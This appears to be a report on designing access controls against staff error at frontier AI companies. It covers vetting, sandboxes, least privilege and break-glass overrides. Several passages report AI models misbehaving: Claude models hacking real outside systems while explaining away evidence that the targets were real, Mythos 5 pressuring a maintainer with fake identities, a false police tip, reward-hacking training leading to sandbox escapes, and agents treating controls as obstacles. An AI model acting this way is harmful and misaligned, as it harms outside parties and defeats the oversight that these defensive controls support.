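# Designing Access Controls for Human Error Inside Frontier AI Companies

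## What staff at a frontier AI company can reach, and what can go wrong by mistake

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Access controls are the rules and mechanisms that determine which people and programs inside such a company can use which systems, and what they can do there. They keep out thieves and spies, and they can also stop an honest, competent employee from doing serious damage by accident. Preventing accidents is a different design problem, because the employee already has permission to use the system and does not know that anything is wrong.

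### What there is to protect

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they hold everything the model has learned. Someone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model outside the company's control or retrain it for purposes the company forbids. In *Setting a High Standard for Frontier Model Security*, a 2023 policy proposal, Costafreda-Fu, Peterson and Illies noted that weights are extremely valuable but easy to copy and send. Researchers load them for experiments and engineers move them onto the servers that handle customer requests, so some people and automated jobs need access to them. Far fewer need standing access, which is permission that a person or account holds all the time, whether or not it is in use. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company has cut the number of human and automated accounts with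 standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data.

A pre-release model is one that staff use inside the company before it is released to the public, if it ever is. It may be more capable than anything on sale and less thoroughly tested. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which covers Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, mentions an internal "Model 2" that was somewhat stronger than the company's Mythos 5 and had not gone through the full set of pre-release tests. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said at a press briefing in September that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). Anthropic's spokesperson also told the news site Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" (IBTimes UK, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and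 OpenAI Reportedly Warn*).

Some of these models run with certain safeguards removed. Classifiers are separate programs that read a model's inputs and outputs and block things such as malware or help with a biological weapon. Safety training teaches the model itself to refuse. For the cybersecurity tests described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic switched the classifiers off and left the safety training in place. In other tests it sometimes uses "helpful-only" versions, which also lack that training. Removing safeguards makes sense here because a tester who wants to know how well a model can break into a computer learns little if a filter stops it at the first attempt. Gioino reports that OpenAI also deliberately left safeguards off in the test during which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

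Training clusters are the large groups of computers on which models learn. Researchers submit training runs to them, and engineers keep them working. A mistake here can damage the model itself without leaking anything. Before it overhauled its training software in April 2026, Anthropic found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works. The company tries hard to avoid this because such training could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. Anthropic traced the fault to several misconfigurations. A misconfiguration is a setting that differs from what its owners intend or believe, such as an open internet connection in a test that everyone thinks is sealed.

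A company uses test environments to find out what a model can do. One might be a mock corporate network with data hidden in it for the model to steal. These environments normally run in a sandbox, an isolated computing system that should keep what runs inside it from affecting anything outside. Anthropic runs its cybersecurity tests on machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. That protects Anthropic, but not the rest of the internet if the sandbox fails to contain the model. Anthropic now accepts that a capable agent can itself be a substantial threat, even when it can't reach anything sensitive.

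All of these systems depend on secrets, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that give their holder access. An engineer who pastes a key into the wrong file gives anyone who can read that file access to everything the key opens. Engineers may also need access to some customer data, meaning users' conversations and documents, to keep the service running and investigate faults.

### Who has access

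Researchers and engineers are the obvious users, and they sometimes change jobs within the company. Anthropic reports that in the spring of 2026 it shifted roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and rotated some researchers onto safeguards. After moves like these, people can keep access from their old jobs unless someone remembers to remove it.

Many users are not employees. Outside vendors supply contractors who talk to models and rate their answers for use in training. Anthropic had about 50,000 people doing this work on its platforms, according to The Next Web. Outside evaluators are far fewer but have deeper access. METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI models, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a single risk report, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Evaluators who measure hacking ability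 work with reduced safeguards, often in environments they built themselves. The AI company and the evaluator then both need to understand correctly what the environment allows.

The newest users are AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser. When an employee starts an agent from their own account, it commonly acts with that employee's permissions. It can use access that the employee has never needed and may have forgotten, and it can work through material much faster than a person. Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, internal documents and the company's codebase so it could check a draft of the August risk report. The review took 24 minutes, The Next Web reports. Anthropic says its internal use of agents has outgrown traditional access control and monitoring, and it is building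 controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than standard.

### Mistakes, shortcuts and malice

An honest mistake is an act that causes harm the person neither intended nor foresaw. A shortcut is a deliberate breach of a rule by someone who means well, usually to get work done. Malice is a deliberate act by someone who wants the harm or accepts it to get something else they want.

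In three invented cases, a model without safeguards ends up connected to the internet, first through a mistake, then a shortcut, then malice. In the first, an engineer sets up a hacking test by copying the configuration of an earlier job, and does not notice that it opens the network connection, which the earlier job needed to download software. In the second, a researcher knows that the test network must stay closed, but a missing software package is holding up a run on a Friday evening. She opens the connection, meaning to close it after the download, and goes home with it still open. In the third, an employee opens the connection so that a friend outside the company can use the model to attack a bank.

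The three cases would look the same to anyone who later checked only the network settings, but they need different remedies. The engineer needed something to show him that the connection was open. The researcher already knew, and an approved way to get the package that same evening would have helped her. The third employee would have looked for a way around both measures.

Some older classifications do not count staff mistakes as insider risk. Costafreda-Fu and colleagues defined accident risk as an unintentional leak through error or malfunction, and insider risk as an intentional breach by someone with authorised access. Under those definitions, a tired researcher who opens a port by mistake is an accident risk, despite being an insider. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier AI companies, instead covers both kinds of conduct in the security recommendations of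 its *Issue Brief*, under the phrase "negligent or malicious behavior by insiders". For both, it recommends limiting what any one person can do alone. This approach is useful but limited, and "negligent" is a poor word for the engineer who copied a file that had worked before.

The Next Web describes a software flag, meant only for internal use at Anthropic, that switched off the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, as well as the logging. From May 2025 to April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic through the contractors' platforms, some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had a model read every human message from the period, and staff then read a selection of the conversations it had marked as high risk. They found no clearly concerning misuse. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone wanted the classifiers off for contractors, so this looks like a mistake.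 In its February 2026 risk assessment, published while the classifiers were still off, Anthropic had not considered the platforms as a source of risk.

On the same platforms, a few contractors deliberately exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a secret that lets a program use a model directly, and used models outside their assigned work. The Next Web does not report what they wanted the models for, so it is unclear whether they were taking a shortcut or acting maliciously.

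A mistake can lie in carrying out a plan or in the plan itself. An engineer who means to close a connection but selects the wrong option has made the first kind. The second kind occurs when an engineer follows a checklist exactly, but the checklist omits one of the routes to the internet. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes a case that looks more like the second kind. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was assigned to make up example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site, and the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. This could have happened without anyone mistyping anything, since live pages picked at random will sooner or later include one where a made-up entry matters.

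### Human error and misbehaviour by the model

The police tip also raises the question of what the model should have done. Human error is something people did or failed to do. A model misbehaves when it acts against its developers' wishes even though the evidence it had should have led it to act otherwise. One event can involve both, and the human error often comes first because it puts the model in a situation it was never supposed to be in.

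Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. In July 2026, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend. The models had read in their instructions that they had no internet access, and they described what they found as part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and thought it had put too much weight on the models' own statements. Its researchers now saw two faults in the models: they had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the targets were real, and they had pursued the task recklessly.

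The best evidence for the revised view comes from resampling. The researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the record, changed the evidence it saw, and checked whether it acted differently. With Mythos 5, clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An older model, Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise covered it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. So the open connection was not the only cause. But Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is the practical case for controls on human error, which can prevent harm even when a model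 behaves badly. Both conclusions are Anthropic's own, and METR has signed an agreement to investigate independently.

Human error can also contribute to the misbehaviour itself. Models learn partly by attempting tasks that a program scores automatically, and a badly built task may reward cheating. During a freeze in April 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for various faults and found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. To see what such faults can do, its researchers trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It misbehaved more than the same model had before that training, and more than several public models. Anthropic hypothesises that such flaws contributed to its own incidents, but does not regard them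 as the sole cause.

A model can also misbehave when its access is configured as intended. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for one of its tests. The Associated Press reports that the model created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malware. Because the testers intended to grant the access, a check for unintended settings would not have flagged it, even if granting it was unwise.

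### Five kinds of control

The traditional way to protect dangerous things is to vet the people who get near them, which means deciding whom to trust through background checks, interviews, clearances or continuing review. Five other kinds of control change the conditions in which people work, regardless of who they are.

Least privilege gives each person, program or AI agent only the access that its current task needs, so that a mistake can do less damage. Sandboxes confine risky models and code, ideally under a default-deny rule, which blocks anything, such as outbound network traffic, that no one has expressly allowed. Automatic scanning checks code and configurations, preferably before they take effect, for misconfigurations and exposed secrets. A confirmation gate halts an action until a person, a second person or an automated reviewer approves it. For example, Anthropic's coding tool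 Claude Code used to ask its user for permission at each turn. Blameless reporting encourages staff to disclose near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not because of luck or a later safeguard. A blameless review then examines what made the mistake possible, without punishing the person who made it in good faith.

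## What vetting people can and cannot do about mistakes

Vetting is not among those five controls because it addresses a different problem. A company vets its staff to find out whether they are honest and loyal, but honest and loyal people still make mistakes. A company that relies on vetting should therefore expect most of its current mistakes to continue. Both premises need some qualification, and even together they don't quite prove this conclusion.

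### What vetting selects for

A background check can turn up a criminal record, an invented degree or an undisclosed second employer. Clearance interviews also cover debts, foreign contacts and anything a blackmailer could use. Nearly all of this bears on whether someone would betray the company or could be pressured into it.

In March 2024 the US Justice Department announced the indictment of a Google employee on charges of moving trade secrets from the company's network to his personal account while secretly affiliating himself with AI companies in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026, according to a Reuters article in The Indian Express. Repeated vetting that covered outside work might have uncovered the affiliation early, but it would not have stopped a colleague from accidentally putting the same files in a public folder.

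Vetting catches some carelessness. The US government's guidelines for granting security clearances count negligent handling of protected information against an applicant, as well as deliberate breaches. But this only catches people whose carelessness someone noticed and recorded. A new graduate has no such record, and neither does an engineer whose last employer never noticed their mistakes.

### Why honest people keep making mistakes

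There is strong evidence that vetting people does not reliably prevent mistakes. Anthropic's classifiers would probably have stayed off on the contractors' platforms for just as long with a more honest workforce. US Air Force crews screened for reliability still mishandled nuclear weapons by mistake. In *Human error: models and management* (2000), the psychologist James Reason argued that the best people often make the worst mistakes and that the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people.

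If circumstances matter that much, replacing the person who made the mistake will not help for long, because the new employee will work under the same access controls and oversight. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists weaknesses in both among the organisational failures that can make a catastrophe more likely.

### How many mistakes vetting could remove

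Vetting could remove most mistakes if a few people made most of them and vetting could identify those people. Suppose instead that at a company with 1,000 employees, 980 make one serious mistake a year and 20 make two, for a total of 1,020. If vetting identified all 20 and the company replaced them with people who make one, the total would fall to 1,000, a drop of about 2%. If vetting identified only half of them, the drop would be about 1%.

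More generally, if a share *p* of the staff err at *k* times the normal rate, replacing them all removes this fraction of the mistakes:

*p*(*k* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*k* − 1))

With *p* at 2%, replacing people who are ten times as error-prone as their colleagues would prevent about 15% of mistakes. Replacing them would halve the total only if they erred 51 times as often, and their managers would probably notice that without a background check. A control that prevents half of everyone's mistakes removes 510 of the original 1,020 without requiring anyone to identify who is careless.

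Vetting does little to prevent mistakes, because anyone can make them, but it can work well against malice, which is concentrated in a few people. If just one of the 1,000 would sell the model's weights, and vetting keeps that person out, the company has removed the whole risk of theft by its own staff.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation counts a wrong label on a chart the same as an open network connection. Real counts would also need to be adjusted for how often each person does the task. An engineer who changes network settings forty times a week will probably make more mistakes with them than a colleague who does it twice a year, even if she takes more care each time. A company that dismissed whoever made the most mistakes could lose its best operators.

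### Care, experience and trust

A company can also vet for carefulness by giving candidates a realistic configuration to check in interviews and by observing how new hires work during a probation period. This could do much better than the 2% in the example because it would affect everyone the company hires. If it lowered the whole staff's error rate by a fifth, 1,020 mistakes a year would become 816. That would be well worth doing, but the company would still need another way to deal with the remaining mistakes.

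Training helps most when people make mistakes because they don't know a rule or how a tool works. An engineer who learns that a flag turns off logging as well as classifiers will be more careful about setting it. Training helps much less when people know the rule but can't see the fact they need to apply it. The engineer who copied an old configuration may have known that hacking tests should stay offline, but not that this one was online.

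Experience also lowers some error rates, especially when something unusual goes wrong and a veteran has seen it before. On routine work it can raise them, because practised people stop looking at each step. Frontier AI companies also keep moving experienced people into unfamiliar work. Anthropic did so in the spring of 2026, and in August OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to improving its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. However skilled these engineers may be, some were presumably new to the systems they had to change.

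Employees may report more of their mistakes if they trust the company, which lets it fix the causes. Vetting, however, establishes only whether the company can trust them. Continuing review can even discourage reports if engineers expect an admitted mistake to count against them when the company next reviews their access. Reporting also helps only if someone acts on the reports. Five people told Reuters that some OpenAI staff had raised concerns about security even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI says it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

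Vetting can reduce mistakes a little, and careful hiring and training can reduce them more, but many mistakes will still happen if a company relies on these measures alone.

### Two kinds of user

Someone who might make a mistake wants the control to work. She doesn't want to leave a test network open, so the most useful thing a designer can do is show her when she has. The warning can explain what is wrong and how to fix it. It can also let her proceed, because controls are sometimes wrong and she may know something the designer didn't. An engineer who needs to stop a runaway job at three in the morning should not have to wait for approval. One answer is break-glass access, an emergency override that anyone authorised can use immediately and the company logs and reviews afterwards.

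Error messages and overrides that help honest users become weaknesses when the user is a thief. He can learn from a message why an upload failed and what to change before the next attempt, or he can use an override to bypass the control. A control against malice has to work even when someone studies it, tries it repeatedly and lies to colleagues about what he is doing. The company therefore has to make sure he can't change or disable it, for instance by enforcing network rules on a machine he can't administer and keeping logs where he can't delete them.

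Controls against error and controls against malice also need different tests, because a warning banner, for example, could prevent mistakes without stopping an attacker. A designer can learn a lot about a control against error by watching ordinary staff use it on a busy day. A control against malice needs testers who try to beat it. RAND, a US research organisation, recommends that AI companies bring in outside red teams to imitate the attackers they expect.

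Some controls serve both aims. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed in an opinion piece that people who audit frontier models should work on locked-down laptops with no USB ports or printer output. Nobody can copy weights from such a machine onto a memory stick by mistake, and a thief has to get the data out through a screen and keyboard, which is slow. One leak they cite is of a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024, reportedly through an employee of another company that had received it legitimately. Another is of Meta's LLaMA, which appeared on the forum 4chan a week after its announcement. Some people suspected that the LLaMA leak was intentional, but Volkov and his co-authors note that the case for the laptops doesn't depend on that.

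More often the designer has to choose between preventing mistakes and preventing deliberate misuse, because the features that help an honest user also help a dishonest one. The five controls take different forms depending on which aim the designer chooses.

| Control | Form against error | Form against malice |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Keeps tools and data that the task does not need out of the way. The user can get more quickly by giving a reason, and the extra access expires by itself. | Someone else decides on every increase. The company checks for people who collect permissions or borrow a colleague's account. |
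| Sandbox | Starts closed and shows plainly whether it can reach the internet. The user can open an approved route. | Other staff enforce the boundary from outside the sandbox. The user cannot change it, and hired testers try to break out. |
| Automatic scanning | Warns the engineer as she saves the file, explains the fault and lets her dismiss a false alarm. | Runs where the engineer cannot switch it off, looks for disguised data and sends its findings to someone else. |
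| Confirmation gate | Names the exact target and the consequence. The same person may confirm. | A second person has to approve after checking the facts independently. |
| Blameless reporting | People describe their own mistakes and keep their jobs. | Colleagues report suspicions in confidence. Investigators preserve the evidence, and the company can discipline or dismiss. |

The last row is the hardest to combine. If a company tells staff they can speak freely and then uses what they say in a disciplinary case, staff will say less next time. The company needs to separate the two processes and say in advance what would move a case from one to the other.

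### Cases that fall between error and malice

No vetting process would reject the researcher who opened the test network on a Friday evening, and a manager might praise her for finishing the run. But controls against error are designed for cooperative users, whereas she knows the rule and wants to bypass it for ten minutes. A boundary she cannot change would stop her, but it would also stop a colleague with a legitimate and urgent reason to open the network, and both would start looking for a way around it.

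She does not need everything in the right-hand column. An override that expired after an hour and notified the network's owner would have prevented most of the risk, without anyone having to decide whether she was trustworthy. Her situation is not unusual. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI employees often modified internal tools, including the sandboxes in which they stress-test new models, and that nobody consistently tested the changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

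Cases where an outsider tricks an employee are harder to classify. Suppose a caller claims to be from the IT department and persuades an engineer to type her password into a fake login page. This is an accident as Costafreda-Fu and colleagues define it, but also an attack, their term for a breach by external, unauthorised actors. The engineer wants the control to work, but she is following the caller's instructions. If the warning has a "continue anyway" option, the caller will have a reason ready for her to click it. The company should therefore build the login to the same standard as controls against malice, for example with a physical key that will not work on a fake page, and keep the instructions as clear as they would be for an honest mistake.

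Once an outsider controls an employee's account, it no longer matters how well the company vetted her, because computers grant permissions to accounts, not people. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into ChatGPT accounts belonging to several OpenAI employees. From there they reached some internal systems, including the repository that holds most of OpenAI's code. An intruder who meant harm would have started with the same access. Reuters does not report that the researchers tricked anyone. They told OpenAI what they had found, and the company says it has taken steps against similar attacks.

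An employee who lets an AI agent work through their account creates the same gap between the person the company vetted and the user of the permissions. The company may have tested the model, which is a kind of vetting, but a test in one setting is weak evidence of how the model will behave on a long task in another. The agent may also treat a control as an obstacle to finishing the task. Mythos 5 showed similar single-mindedness in Anthropic's resampling experiments.

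A visible warning with an override is a poor safeguard for agents, because an agent can read the explanation and use the override in the same second. Companies should build boundaries around agents that hold against deliberate attempts to cross them, even if nobody thinks the agent is malicious, and keep the explanations and overrides for the person in charge. Agents also remove the accidental protection that dense material provides, because they can search it easily. The people who spoke to Reuters said OpenAI's main code repository was dense enough to put off some people who might have gone looking for secrets.

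### What controls against error leave undone

A recent case at OpenAI is a strong reminder that companies still need vetting. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineering lead there, with using a hidden device to intercept conversations. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the criminal complaint describes a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a conference-room television. Alfozan had no authority to use the room, which had no camera at the time. After finding the recorder, OpenAI installed a camera, which the FBI says then filmed him checking behind the television. OpenAI dismissed him and says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

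Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and is not charged with espionage. By late November, prosecutors had told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*, which draws on reporting by *The New York Times*. They also said that they had found trade-secret material on his computer and 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of which allegedly captured OpenAI meetings. After the judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody, citing his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). His trial is set for 20 January, according to Hindustan Times, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

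If the allegations are true, controls against error would not have prevented this. A sign saying that the room was for executives would not have kept him out, and he had no reason to report himself. Access controls built to resist someone who means to get past them might have worked, such as a lock he couldn't open or the secure rooms that Volkov and colleagues recommend, where people hand over their phones at the door and staff regularly search for devices left inside.

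Vetting might also have helped, though it's less clear how much. Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family tried several times to recruit Alfozan for an AI project, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. A continuing review might have picked up those approaches. But engineers at these companies get job offers all the time, and many have family or professional ties abroad, so a review that treated either as a warning sign would mostly flag innocent people. Prosecutors left open whether he wanted to advance his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. None of these accounts describes how OpenAI vetted him, so we can't tell whether better vetting would have made a difference.

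Vetting removes few mistakes, but a company that dropped it and relied on helpful warnings would be exposed to the rare employee who wants to do harm. A sensible company pays for both and does not count spending on one as progress on the other.

### How the main standards treat insiders

Published security standards for frontier AI companies mostly treat insiders as a threat. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should withstand. Insider threats first appear at the third level, alongside criminal syndicates. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct attack vectors in it, for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. This scale leaves out an engineer who makes a mistake, because she isn't attacking anything.

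Some of the recommended measures would also help prevent mistakes. RAND advises companies to reduce the number of people authorised to access weights, and someone without access can neither steal them nor delete them by accident. It also recommends insider threat programmes, which can cover carelessness as well as malicious intent. But monitoring for unusual behaviour will miss an engineer who makes a mistake while doing her normal job.

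The omission matters more for know-how than for weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to techniques for improving AI systems, with 44 attack vectors and another five levels, again matched to the capacity of adversaries. Some of these insights can escape in a brief conversation or from a screen that someone else can see, so a well-meaning researcher could give one away over dinner at a conference or while using a laptop on a train.

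CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Companies that sign it set themselves a security goal, and the measures that follow include protecting unreleased model weights and guarding against insider threats, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). For insider threats, the Code calls for background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights and for sandboxes around the models, which work whoever the user is.

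The Code covers some mistakes through its general wording. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the aim as preventing "unauthorized releases, access, or theft". Theft requires intent, but an engineer who uploads weights to a public site by mistake has made an unauthorised release. In the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories also recognise the importance of continually assessing whether their safeguards work. A company that took this seriously would find a sandbox that someone had left open as well as one that someone had broken. However, the Code treats insider threats separately but not honest error, so a company could concentrate on background checks and believe that it had dealt with the risk from its insiders.

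California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". That wording does not depend on motive, so it can include an employee who copies weights to the wrong server, but the law leaves the choice of controls to the company. A hacking test that someone accidentally connects to the internet need not move any weights, so it fits better under the part of the framework where developers describe how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

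## Giving each person and program only the access it needs

Even standards written to defend against attackers advise companies to reduce the number of people who can access model weights. The principle behind that advice is about fifty years old, and the paper best known for it justifies it mainly as a precaution against accidents.

### Two principles from 1975

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One is least privilege. They wrote that its main benefit is that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". Levchenko showed the same page to his computer security students in *Principles* (2017).

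Suppose an engineer writes a script to clear out old files and gets the folder name wrong. If his account can delete files anywhere, another team can lose a month of training. Allowing the account to delete files only in his own team's storage limits the harm to an afternoon's disruption for his team.

Saltzer and Schroeder credit E. Glaser with suggesting in 1965 the principle of fail-safe defaults, under which nobody has access until someone grants it. They argue that if a system lists the people it should let in, anyone left off by mistake will be refused and complain, so the error is soon noticed. If it lists the people it should keep out, anyone left off by mistake gets in, which they warn may go unnoticed in normal use. Similarly, the missing classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms didn't stop anyone's work.

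Least privilege therefore reduces the damage from mistakes in using access, and fail-safe defaults reduce the damage from mistakes in granting it.

### A request for a model checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved partway through training. Suppose a researcher wants to load last Tuesday's checkpoint to see whether the model had already learned to cheat on its tasks. She has no standing access to it, but she can request just-in-time access, which is granted for a stated purpose and expires automatically.

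OpenAI and Google have both described systems of this kind. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) explained how a service called AccessManager handled requests on the computers where the company trained its models. The company has since changed its research systems, so that account is out of date. Google describes a similar arrangement for the services that run its products in a document updated in June 2026.

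The researcher starts by choosing a role, which is a named set of permissions. Without guidance, she may pick the broadest one she recognises, because she can be sure it will work. To discourage this, OpenAI used GPT-4 to suggest more specific roles that would grant access to the resource a user searched for. People still had to check the suggestions, because the model could propose the wrong role. At Google, the researcher would be an "eligible" member of the role, meaning that she could request its permissions but would not have them yet.

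Next she states her purpose. Saltzer and Schroeder called this kind of rule a "prescript". It requires a person to do something before getting access, which gives people a chance to judge whether the access is needed. A blank text box is a weak prescript because people can type "testing" and move on. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a book chapter based on practice at Google, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues recommend linking the request to something software can check, such as a support ticket or a bug report. For the researcher, the software could compare the checkpoint she requested with the one named in her experiment plan. If she had picked the wrong run from a list of similar names, she would find out before loading anything.

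The request then goes to an approver. OpenAI's policies determined who could approve access to each resource, and access to storage containing model weights needed approval from more than one person. In May 2025, Anthropic listed two-party authorisation for access to weights among its more than 100 security controls.

A second person can catch a mistake only if they understand the request and feel free to refuse it. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not want to refuse a manager or someone asking in person. They suggest letting approvers refer doubtful cases to a security team afterwards, or having an independent person audit a share of the approvals. They also prefer requests for one specific action. Approvers know much better what they are agreeing to when the request is to "read this checkpoint until six o'clock" than when it is to "join the training administrators". The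 researcher has to wait for an answer to either kind of request.

Approved access has a time limit. Google's temporary grants typically last less than a day, and OpenAI set grants for sensitive resources to expire unless someone renewed them. Nobody has to remember to remove the researcher's access when she finishes the experiment or changes teams.

Expiry has two gaps, though. If a system checks her permission only when her job starts and then reuses the stored result, the job could keep reading weights long after her grant ended. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to check every access, and to update any stored result when someone's authority changed. Expiry also doesn't delete copies. If she has downloaded the checkpoint to another machine, it will still be there after her grant ends, so it is safer to let her run the test where the checkpoint already is.

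Finally, the system logs who got access to what, when, and why. For its most sensitive roles, Google has someone audit every grant by hand afterwards. The auditors look for abuse and for ways to make future grants unnecessary. If three researchers request the same checkpoint every week to run the same test, the company should probably build a tool that runs the test for them.

### Overrides for emergencies

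Break-glass access takes its name from fire alarms. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* explains fail-safe defaults with a similar example, a shop's emergency exit with an alarm on it. People outside can't get in through it, and people inside may use it only in an emergency.

A company needs an override partly because access controls can fail. A bad update could make the system refuse everyone, including the people trying to repair it. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving the override to very few people, normally the engineers responsible for keeping the service running, and monitoring every use. For some systems, they also recommend making it work only from particular rooms with extra physical security. The team should test the override regularly, because one that hasn't been tested recently may not work when it's needed.

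Google is stricter with its most critical services, where even emergency access needs another person's approval. It makes an exception for lockouts, when nobody can get in by the usual route. For lockouts, it keeps special login keys offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records everything anyone does with them.

An AI company could sensibly decide whether an engineer needs approval in an emergency based on what the engineer needs to do. An engineer can safely stop a runaway job alone, because the job can usually restart from its last checkpoint. Copying weights to a new location is much harder to undo and can usually wait for a colleague to review it, so it should need approval even in an emergency.

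Emergency access also makes some mistakes more likely. It often bypasses the usual safety checks, so a tired engineer under pressure works with the most power and the least protection. Barrett and colleagues add that people can start using the override every day if nobody reviews its use carefully. Google usually leaves that review to the engineer's own team, for example at a weekly meeting. Teammates know the work well enough to notice when someone used the override because the normal tool couldn't do the job.

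### Separating the right to read from the right to delete

Access to a checkpoint can mean permission to read it, save a new file beside it, overwrite it or delete it. Few people or programs need all four permissions. The table shows how a company might divide them for one store of checkpoints.

| User | Read | Add new files | Overwrite or delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher testing an old checkpoint | That checkpoint, for one day | No | No |
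| Training job | Checkpoints from its own run | Yes | No |
| Clean-up job | File names and dates only | No | Files past an agreed date |
| AI agent writing up results | Test results, not weights | No, it saves its report elsewhere | No |

This division helps most with the training job, which has to save checkpoints for weeks but doesn't need to replace the old ones. If someone restarts the job with the wrong settings, it can fill the store with useless files but can't destroy the good ones.

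Google applies a similar distinction to commands. Its engineers reach many systems through safe proxies, which are programs between a person and a server that run only an approved set of commands. An engineer can check how much of a resource is in use without asking anyone, but deleting files can require a second person's approval. In a case study of these proxies, Google describes a command that can turn off a server. An engineer who specifies its target too broadly can stop several services by accident. A proxy can make changes such as restarts take effect gradually, which gives people time to notice a mistake before it reaches every machine.

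Thieves mostly want to read weights, while the obvious accidents involve deleting or overwriting them. A person can also publish weights by accident, which requires permission to read them in one place and write to another. A company can prevent this by barring any account that can read unreleased weights from writing to publicly visible storage. The researcher can still do her test and probably won't notice the restriction.

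### Separate identities for AI agents

Barrett and colleagues argue against letting any tool inherit authority, as an AI agent commonly does when it works through an employee's account. They give the example of an automated job that sends a new settings file to a group of web servers. If the job logs in as the user that runs the servers, a bug could shut them all down. The engineers could instead give the job permission only to deliver a settings file. A bug could still send a bad file to every server, so Barrett and colleagues also suggest a separate program that limits how quickly the job can move from one server to the next.

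The same approach would give each agent its own identity, with permissions for its current task and a record of who started it. An agent should never have more access than the employee who started it, and should usually have much less. An agent asked to find out why a test failed needs to read the test's code and results, but not the customer data that the employee can still access from a job she did last year. Separate identities also let an investigator tell from the logs whether a person or an agent deleted a file. If many jobs share one credential, nobody can restrict one of them without affecting the rest.

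Anthropic now requires its internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate, so a service can no longer connect just because it is inside the company's network. Google recommends that its cloud customers let agents take on a role only when a task needs it, instead of holding the role permanently. This shortens the time an agent has powers it isn't using. It does little when the agent has misunderstood the task, because the agent will then request the wrong role at the wrong time and mistakenly report that it needs it.

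The same Google guidance describes using agents as approvers that check each request against its ticket, so people don't have to do this slow work by hand. This could work well for routine requests. But if one agent writes the ticket, another requests access and a third approves it, all three may run on the same model and share a mistaken assumption. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once. For access to weights, at least one approver should be a person who knows what the experiment is for.

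### How far a mistake reaches

Suppose a researcher has worked on three teams in two years and can write to 400 data stores. Her current work needs 8 of them, so the company removes her access to the other 392. How many of her slips will this block?

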